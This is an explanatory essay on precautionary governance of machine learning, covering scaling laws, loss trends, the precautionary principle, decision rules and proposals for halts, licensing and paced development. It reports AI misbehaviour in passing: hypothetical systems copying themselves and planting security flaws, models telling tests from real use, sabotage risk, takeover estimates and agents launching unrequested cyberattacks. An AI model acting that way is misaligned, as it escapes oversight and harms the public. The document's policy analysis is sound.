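# Precautionary governance of machine learning systems as their data and capability grow

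## What the systems are, and what precaution means

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Machine learning systems translate text, recommend videos, screen job applications and write computer code, and the newest can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of their progress has come from more examples and computing power. Precautionary governance is the attempt to protect society from serious harm from that growth before anyone has established that the harm will occur. It borrows the precautionary principle from environmental law, and people disagree about whether the principle suits machine learning and what it would require.

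The dispute centres on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and especially on frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time. Capability here means what a system can do when asked or set to do it, not what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but almost never write one.

### How a model learns from data

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how the model's error is measured. Developers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. The error on that token is the negative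 natural logarithm of this probability. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The average error over a whole text is called the cross-entropy loss, or the loss. Training means computing the loss on a batch of text, adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeating with the next batch.

This phase is pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as building a predictor on a very large body of data, and says that most other techniques only harness the resulting intelligence. In post-training, which comes next, developers refine the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*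 that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

More data helps because a small collection of text has few examples of any rare word, fact or step of reasoning, and a model with billions of parameters can fit the accidental details of those few examples. A larger collection reduces the influence of those details and adds rarer patterns. Since the model learns the common patterns first, it learns less from each further addition.

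In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at the company DeepMind turned this into a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and training compute grow. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. For example, no model can reliably predict which colour a stranger is about to name. A/N^a is the error due to the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the error due to the finite amount of data.

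Hoffmann and colleagues put b at 0.28. Doubling the data therefore cuts the data term by about 18 percent, since it divides the term by 2^0.28, or about 1.21. Halving the term takes roughly twelve times the data. With their other constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34), Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give a model term of 0.083, a data term of 0.163 and a loss of 1.94. Doubling the data would lower the loss to 1.91, a fall of only 1.5 percent. Whether that fall matters depends on what a slightly better predictor can do in the world, which the formula does not measure.

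### What has changed since 2022

The Chinchilla formula is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it to data recovered from the original paper's charts and got a data exponent of about 0.37, which means that doubling the data would cut the data term by 22 percent. Developers have abandoned the formula's advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models now go up to 100 times beyond that ratio because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run.

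Pretraining no longer accounts for most of what a model can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, observes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

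There are other such cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must have come from stages after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose parameters can be downloaded. He found that with pretraining loss held constant, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to the leading companies' closed models.

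The gains after pretraining are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up in capability to about the time developers began using reinforcement learning more heavily, but one of its four metrics showed no speed-up. That metric gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and recent training has not concentrated on those conditions. This complicates regulation by size, because a regulator cannot tell from the number of tokens or the loss how capable the finished system will be.

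Progress in pretraining itself then picked up again. In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of the models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The losses are for 13 models on a single fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Two straight lines fit the points, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, from February 2026 on. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. It fell by 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second. Under the Chinchilla formula, steadily doubling the data would instead make loss fall more and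 more slowly, since each doubling removes the same share of a term that earlier doublings have already shrunk.

The significance of the break is less clear. Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but grants that the sample of text is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused computing power all at once.

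*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, and that two broad indices of capability show no matching break. Anthropic's loss curve also seems to have steepened in 2026, though less distinctly, because it had been less flat before. It seems safe to conclude that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than in the years before, and part of this was probably catching up. Concluding that the capability of the whole field suddenly jumped would require other evidence.

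### Three ways in which data grows

When people say a system grows with its data, they may mean more human writing, data that models produce, or records of how users respond.

Collections of human writing have grown in size and quality. In 2019 a standard public collection held about 9 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025 public collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained separate models to pick out the useful pages. Patel and Han compared the effects of better data and better model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it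 by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn against applying this ratio to frontier models, because those models have room to absorb poor text and because design work mattered for them mainly by making very large training runs possible.

Data from models comes in two forms. A developer can have one model write text for another to learn from, called synthetic data. Or the developer can give a model thousands of problems with checkable answers, let it try each one many times, and train it on the successful attempts. Computing power, rather than the amount people have written, limits the supply of this data. It is still unclear how far synthetic text can extend a collection without making the model worse. Patel and Han did not test this. They observe that if synthetic text cannot extend a collection far, the main driver of progress in pretraining will stall, though they have no particular reason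 to expect that.

Feedback from users includes ratings, corrections, choices between two answers and, on a video or shopping site, every click. It accumulates as a by-product of use, so a system with more users gathers more of it. Unlike the other two, it records what people approved of or clicked on at a given moment. Developers who train on it are using a proxy objective, a measurable target that a system optimises in place of what people value. A model can meet such a target very well while serving its users badly.

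### Welfare, externality and oversight

Harm to society is distinct from harm to a particular user and needs its own measure. Societal welfare is how well people fare overall, including those who neither build nor use the system. This definition doesn't specify how to combine gains and losses across people. A system that makes most people slightly richer and a few destitute raises welfare on a plain sum, but may lower it on a sum that gives extra weight to the worst off. People who disagree about AI policy sometimes agree on the facts and differ over this weighting.

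An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. If a company sells a writing tool to a swindler who uses it to defraud a pensioner, the company and the swindler both gain from a sale in which the pensioner had no part. The effect can also be good, as when a laboratory uses a model to find a drug and patients who have never heard of the model recover. Externalities are the usual economic reason for public intervention. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will take more risk than is good for everyone and invest too little in work that mostly benefits others, such as safety research.

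Human oversight means the arrangements by which people can understand, check, correct or stop a system. The phrase covers at least three different arrangements, so a law that calls for "human oversight" without saying which one it means leaves much undecided. A person may approve each decision before it takes effect, as when a caseworker signs every refusal of benefits that a model proposes. A person may monitor a system as it runs and step in when something looks wrong. Or an institution, such as a regulator, a court or a company's board, may have the power to shut the system down. Approval takes more staff time as decisions multiply, and monitoring depends on someone noticing problems. An institution with the power to stop a system needs reliable information about it. Providing that information is one purpose of an audit, which is an examination of a system or its developer by someone other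 than those who built it.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle began as *Vorsorge*, a German word for care taken in advance. In the 1970s, West Germany faced dying forests and polluted seas, and its lawmakers restricted substances they suspected of causing the damage, although the evidence was inconclusive. The English name is a translation of *Vorsorgeprinzip*.

The precautionary principle became a global standard at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration uses the term precautionary "approach". The United States has resisted the word "principle" in negotiations of this kind because a legal principle can be binding, and a court can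 strike down a decision that violates it.

Six years later a group of environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and issued a more demanding statement. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and they placed the burden of proof on those who propose the activity rather than on the public. The Wingspread statement does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective.

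The European Commission took a middle course in its communication of February 2000. It noted that the European treaties prescribe the precautionary principle only once, for the environment, and never define it. The Commission held that in practice the principle also applies to human, animal and plant health, and it set out a procedure instead of a definition. Officials start with a preliminary scientific evaluation, which must show reasonable grounds for concern. Their measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to revision as knowledge improves. European courts have since treated precaution as a general principle of EU law.

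These texts draw on two versions of the precautionary principle. The weak version holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. A government may act against a grave threat before there is proof, may weigh the costs, and generally has to make the case for acting. The strong version requires the proponent to show that an activity is safe before it goes ahead. If the evidence stays inconclusive, an AI developer could continue under the weak version unless the government chose to step in, but would have to wait under the strong one. A developer might try to meet the strong version's burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

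The legal scholar Richard Stewart, sorting the many formulations in 2002, placed two rules between the two. One is to keep an activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm, by a safety margin. The other is to require the best available safeguards unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk. Both have counterparts in AI policy. For example, a capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards or a halt are required. It applies the idea of a safety margin to a quantity much harder to measure than the concentration of a chemical.

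### Deciding before the evidence is in

Precaution is meant to solve a timing problem that is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, society could change it cheaply but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, firms, workers and cities have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Cars are a standard example. Few people in 1900 foresaw that they would lead to suburbs and smog, and by 1960 most cities could not do without them. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct and keeping technologies flexible for as long as possible, rather than forbidding whatever society cannot foresee.

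Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early on weak evidence may entrench measures that do not work. If they wait for conclusive evidence, it may come after the damage. For Collingridge, the trouble with waiting is that the technology becomes entrenched. In the evidence dilemma, bad rules can become entrenched too, and the systems change while researchers are studying them. In the same review, Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release have become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

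OpenAI's loss figures are a small example of how the delay arises. Cotra and Denain date the break in the trend to February 2026, the month Bengio and colleagues published their review, which judged it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. The public could not see the break until late November, when OpenAI chose to release the figures. For months, nobody outside the company could act on the evidence, which suggests that part of the dilemma comes from who holds the data and that disclosure rules might reduce that part.

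People take four positions on precaution, depending on how they weigh the risk of acting too early against the risk of acting too late. Advocates of holding back want developers to build nothing more capable until they can show that it is safe, to a standard that outsiders accept. Advocates of pacing would let development continue but limit how fast frontier capability advances, so that safeguards and oversight can keep up. A third group would regulate the uses of AI that can hurt people, leave model development mostly alone, and spend on making society harder to damage. Supporters of innovation first would let development run and deal with harms as they appear, because they count the benefits lost to delay as a harm too.

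## The case for holding back until safety is shown

Advocates of holding back want developers to show that a more capable system is safe before they build or release it. A company that sells a new kitchen appliance does not usually have to prove to a regulator that it is safe. If some of the appliances catch fire, the owners sue, the company pays and the design improves. Advocates think this process would fail for frontier models.

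### Why the burden would fall on developers

Suing after an accident works only if money or repairs can make up for the damage. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warn of an irreparable harm, the loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. A system with a goal its developers did not intend might copy itself across servers, or plant security flaws in the code it writes and exploit them later. Companies might also hand over control, because paying people to check a system's decisions is expensive and competitors could skip those checks.

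Many of the harms would also be externalities. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues that AI developers do not pay for harms that spread thinly across society. In one of his examples, people posted ChatGPT's answers on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, after OpenAI released the chatbot. The answers looked reliable but were often wrong, and the forum banned them all because it could not check them one by one. The forum had to deal with the errors while OpenAI gained users. In a catastrophe, far more of the harm would go uncompensated, since no company has the assets to compensate a whole country.

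Regulators could step in early if they knew what a system could do, but its abilities often surprise even its developers. Kolt describes a model that failed at logic and mathematics questions until longer training alone brought it to near-perfect accuracy. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers often discover abilities only after release. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out, because a slightly different setting or further training may bring it out. If regulators had to prove danger before acting, they could not restrict a dangerous system until someone found a test that revealed the danger.

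The last premise, that evidence of catastrophe comes too late to use, is one side of the evidence dilemma. Governments took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and Bengio and colleagues think decades could be too long for AI.

The premise about costs is the least controversial, since it is ordinary economics. The argument depends most on the premise about irreversible harm, which has the least direct evidence because nobody has yet seen a permanent loss of control. If people could repair every harm from AI, surprising abilities and late evidence would be damaging but tolerable.

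Bengio and colleagues also have a practical reason for placing the burden of proof on developers. Developers know their own systems best, and governments may not be able to build the same expertise quickly. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to demonstrate that their plans keep risks "within acceptable limits", but leave governments to set those limits.

### Halts and licences

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium.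 It did not oppose AI research in general, and it asked for more work on making existing systems accurate and interpretable. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but the companies went on training more powerful models.

In October 2025 the same organisation, the Future of Life Institute, issued the shorter and more demanding *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition, with no fixed end date, on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is separate from safety, so the ban would remain if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe but the public did not want one.

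The statement's signatories come from across the political spectrum. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute counts about 134,000 signatures on its page of open letters. The statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists, or how a developer could tell in advance that a training run would produce superintelligence.

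Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models on human feedback, made a different argument for stopping in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody, including the president of the United States, can stop them. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past cases to check them against.

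Christiano mainly worries that developers will be unable to stop when they need to. If a company holds back a very powerful system for safety but has weak security, a rival could steal the system and leave the company unable to keep waiting. He therefore told Patel that the laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying of that work, "I think they should stop that right now." *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he would slow down until developers have the means to slow down later, which in practice means "not training GPT-7". He would lift the halt once they had those means, which is an easier condition to meet than proof that superintelligence is safe.

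Bengio and colleagues want requirements that take effect automatically when a system reaches a capability threshold and relax if progress slows. They would not halt development today, but governments would need the power to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to stop it if worrying abilities appeared.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, think licensing is not enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades. They argue that nobody, including the regulators who would judge license applications, knows how to align advanced AI, or get it to pursue what people value. They also oppose waiting to pause until later, because developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear,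 and once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train next.

In principle, a strict licensing authority could have the same effect as a ban. If nobody can yet show convincingly that the most capable systems are safe, it would refuse every application for them. But an authority under pressure from industry and ministers might approve a weak application, and a ban would make that harder.

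### A worked decision

Decision theory offers a way to test the claim that a small chance of disaster justifies delay. Suppose a developer has finished a system that is either benign or harmful, and nobody knows which. The developer can deploy it now or delay for further testing. The figures in the first two columns are invented and represent the welfare of everyone affected.

| | System is benign | System is harmful | Worst result | Largest regret |
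|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 950 |
| Delay | +70 | −50 | −50 | 30 |

Delaying a benign system loses 30 points in postponed benefits. If the system is harmful, delay still loses 50 points through testing and a product that never ships, but it avoids the disaster.

The most familiar rule is to maximise expected value, which weights each result by its probability. If p is the chance that the system is harmful, deploying is worth 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. Delaying is worth 70(1 − p) − 50p, or 70 − 120p. The two are equal when p is 30/980, about 3.1 percent, and delaying is better when p is higher. At 10 percent, deploying is worth −10 and delaying is worth 58.

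Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, use the same formula for a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and operating. The threshold is the loss from treating a healthy patient, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from treating a sick one. With a loss of 30 points and a gain of 950, the threshold is about 3 percent. If delaying a benign system instead meant a loss of 100 points, with the same gain, the threshold would rise to about 9.5 percent, so much of the dispute about precaution is over how much is lost by delay.

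Maximin requires no probabilities. The decision maker finds the worst result of each option and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Since −50 is better than −1,000, the decision maker delays.

Minimax regret, which also needs no probabilities, means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. Deploying a harmful system yields −1,000 when delay would have yielded −50, a regret of 950. Delaying a benign system has a regret of 30, so the choice is again to delay.

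Maximin and minimax regret lead to delay whenever harm is possible, however small the chance. This is useful when nobody can estimate the chance. It is also a weakness, because a one-in-a-billion chance of harm affects the choice as much as a one-in-ten chance. Kolt proposes a compromise in which regulators keep cost-benefit analysis but give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Partial knowledge can change the result under minimax regret. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of harm between zero and 5 percent, and the decision maker measures regret in expected value. At 5 percent, deploying is worth 45 and delaying 64, so the largest regret from deploying is 19. The largest regret from delaying is still 30, which occurs if the chance is zero, so the rule now favours deployment. In general, the rule favours delay when the midpoint of the range is above 3.1 percent. If the range ran from zero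 to 10 percent, the midpoint would be 5 percent and the decision maker should delay. Evidence that lowers the top of the range can therefore justify deployment without proving that the risk is zero.

### When delay is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle forbids every option. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, applies his criticism to AI, arguing that restrictions could prevent harm but could also delay vaccines and other medical advances. If a threat of serious harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids the restriction as well as the technology. Sunstein calls the principle "incoherent" for this reason, and "hopelessly vague" because it does not specify how much precaution is appropriate.

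The objection applies when both options in the table have the same worst result. This would happen if a benign system would have designed a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic, so that delaying it yielded −1,000 instead of +70. Maximin then provides no basis for choosing between them. Sunstein suspects that people miss such cases because they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and trust whatever seems natural. That may explain why the principle is popular, but it does not show that delay is as dangerous as deployment in any particular case.

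The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to this kind of objection in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), where he defends maximin only under conditions taken from John Rawls. Decision makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject must have possible outcomes that they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Precaution then does not forbid everything, because it applies only when the cautious option has a tolerable worst case. Delay would qualify in the original table if 30 points of lost benefit mattered little, but not in the version with the pandemic.

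Daniel Steel, also a philosopher, puts the limit on the precaution itself. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), he requires a precaution to be proportionate, which means consistent and efficient. To be consistent, whoever applies the principle must fix in advance how grave a harm has to be, and how good the evidence for it, to justify action, and then apply the same test to the precaution. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to stop a training run, a regulator must ask whether stopping it also opens a plausible route to catastrophe. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass. If a licence and a moratorium would prevent the same harm, Steel's test favours the licence because it is less burdensome.

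These replies answer the charge that precaution is incoherent, since a regulator can follow either of them without forbidding every option. They do less to answer the charge of vagueness, because someone still has to decide how plausible a catastrophe must be before it counts. Gardiner's second condition is hard to apply to AI, because a patient whose treatment depends on faster research does not regard the benefits as a minor extra. His first condition is a problem for anyone who cites a 10 percent risk of takeover. If the figure is reliable, maximin does not apply and the decision should rest on expected value, but if it is unreliable, it cannot show that the risk is above the threshold. Steel's consistency test depends on disputed facts, such as whether a halt in one country would give the lead to a less careful developer elsewhere.

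### Possibilities that nobody has listed

All these rules assume that the decision maker can list what might happen. Dominitz and Manski relax this assumption by giving each possible state of the world a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how far it counts as possible. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to one. They then multiply the regret in each state by its degree. If the benign state has a degree of 1 and the harmful state 0.01, the largest weighted regret is 9.5 for deploying and 30 for delaying, so their version of minimax regret favours deployment, whereas the unweighted version would favour delay however remote the harmful state was.

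The second step is to add a residual state, which stands for everything that nobody thought to list. Its results are unknown, but the decision maker may be able to put limits on them. Suppose the residual state has a degree of 0.05, and delay does better in it by between 100 and 1,000 points. The weighted regret from deploying could then reach 50, which is more than 30, so the choice switches to delay. The other rule that Dominitz and Manski extend, which adds up weighted welfare, gives no clear answer, because deployment leads by 20.5 points in the listed states and delay leads by anywhere from 5 to 50 in the residual state.

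This makes precise the intuition that people should be more careful with things they do not understand. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that surprises will mostly count against deployment. If deployment could turn out better than delay by up to 1,000 points in the residual state, the largest weighted regret would be 50 for both choices. Sunstein's objection would then apply again, because a halt may also have unforeseen consequences. Advocates of holding back need a reason to expect worse surprises from new systems than from waiting, and their best one is that a delay is usually easier to reverse than a deployment.

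### How a safety case, a licence and a moratorium would work

Industries such as aviation and medical devices already use safety cases. In the version Bengio and colleagues propose for AI, the government first sets the level of risk it will accept. The developer identifies the ways its system could cause serious harm and describes the safeguards against each. It then makes claims that evidence could prove false, such as that the model cannot help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and supports them with test results and models of possible outcomes. Government experts and outside auditors examine the argument and run their own tests. If a claim later turns out to be false, the developer is liable.

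A safety case is easier to make for a weak system than for a strong one, so a requirement to make one becomes stricter as capability grows. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues think people who disagree about how powerful AI will become could still agree on the requirement. Its weak point is that tests cannot conclusively show that a model lacks an ability, so Bengio and colleagues want large safety margins until testing improves.

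A licence turns the safety case into a condition for going ahead. Bengio and colleagues name most of the necessary powers but do not arrange them into a procedure. One plausible order is this:

1. The developer registers a planned training run, including its data and computing power. Small, predictable models are exempt.
2. The developer submits a safety case for the training itself, since someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.
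3. The regulator refuses permission or grants it with conditions, such as security strong enough to keep out government hackers.
4. Auditors have access to the model throughout training. If it reaches a capability threshold, the developer stops until stronger safeguards are in place.
5. The developer applies again before release and afterwards reports any incidents. The regulator can suspend the licence.

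Under a moratorium, developers cannot apply for permission to train the most capable systems. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, which amounts to a licence, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Chinchilla, a model from 2022, took about 6 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, so it would have needed approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and would have been illegal to train. People could keep using existing models.

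To enforce the limit, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and keep inspectors at the data centres. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. States that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then stronger measures to disrupt their work.

The plan also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a legal training run five years from now could match the capability of one 243 times larger today, and monitoring large data centres would no longer be enough. The research ban would cover work that makes general-purpose models more capable, with exceptions for specific applications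 such as self-driving cars.

The coalition could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. It would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt would give up useful abilities and the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think racing towards superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people could control the most powerful technology ever built.

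## The case for continuing at a controlled pace

Advocates of pacing agree with advocates of a halt that frontier models could do irreversible harm and that competition pushes developers to take too much risk. But they think people can reduce the risk while development continues, as long as restrictions tighten with capability and developers slow down when safeguards fall behind. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a comment in which Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares the two approaches to driving. A pause is like stepping on the brakes, while pacing is like not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off.

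The most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

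In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. Pacing would let society go faster when security is good and slower when its institutions cannot keep up. But Leicht concedes that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, so any particular version is hard to defend even though the general idea is easy to support.

### Why slow down now

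Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 made little sense, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to align later systems would, he says, have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to go wrong in instructive ways, so researchers can see how bad behaviour arises and test ways of preventing it. Amodei believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

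This explains why alignment research would gain more from a delay now than in 2023. It is less convincing as a criticism of the 2023 letter, whose signatories also wanted time to write safety protocols with outside experts. Much of that work can be done without a dangerous model to study. Amodei now lists time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too.

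Two developments changed his mind. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Also, since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Researchers improve models by thinking of experiments, writing the code, running it and interpreting the results. If a model can do part of this work, the next model arrives sooner. That model can do more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still. As an invented example, if the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the second would take six months, the third would take three, and all the rest would arrive before the end of the second year. Real research would not follow this series for long, because experiments need chips and time to run. But even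 the first few steps would leave people much less time to test each model before it helped to build another.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes Amodei's description of recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are routine practices that companies have followed for years, such as having a model write code to filter training data. At the other end is what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build its successor, which would build another, without any human intervention or understanding. Models cannot do this yet, but he thinks they may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let them.

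METR found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Advocates of pacing fear that people's ability to understand and control the models will not grow as quickly.

### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to put a particular safeguard in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. A developer that doubts that a model will ever reach the threshold gives up little by making the promise. Anthropic published the first company framework built on such commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union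 have built on them.

The threshold for AI research shows how a commitment works, step by step. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's version was as follows:

1. **The ability.** The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic.
2. **The test.** Anthropic assesses each new frontier model. One of its early benchmarks for autonomous work used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Testers need to get the model's best performance, for example by letting it try a task many times and keeping the best attempt, or they will underestimate it.
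3. **The safeguard.** Anthropic must produce an "affirmative case", which identifies the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explains how the company has reduced them. This is close to a safety case.
4. **If the safeguard is not ready.** Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, it also had to reduce the risk in the meantime.

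The test was a weak point. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to a doubtful result, because the extra scrutiny did not depend on settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

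Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons lead to more concrete safeguards. In the design Anthropic described in 2024, the company controls who can access a model, and smaller models called classifiers screen requests and answers to block harmful exchanges as they happen. Slower checks look for anything that got through, and staff patch newly discovered ways around the defences. Anthropic has committed to keeping protections at this level whatever its competitors do.

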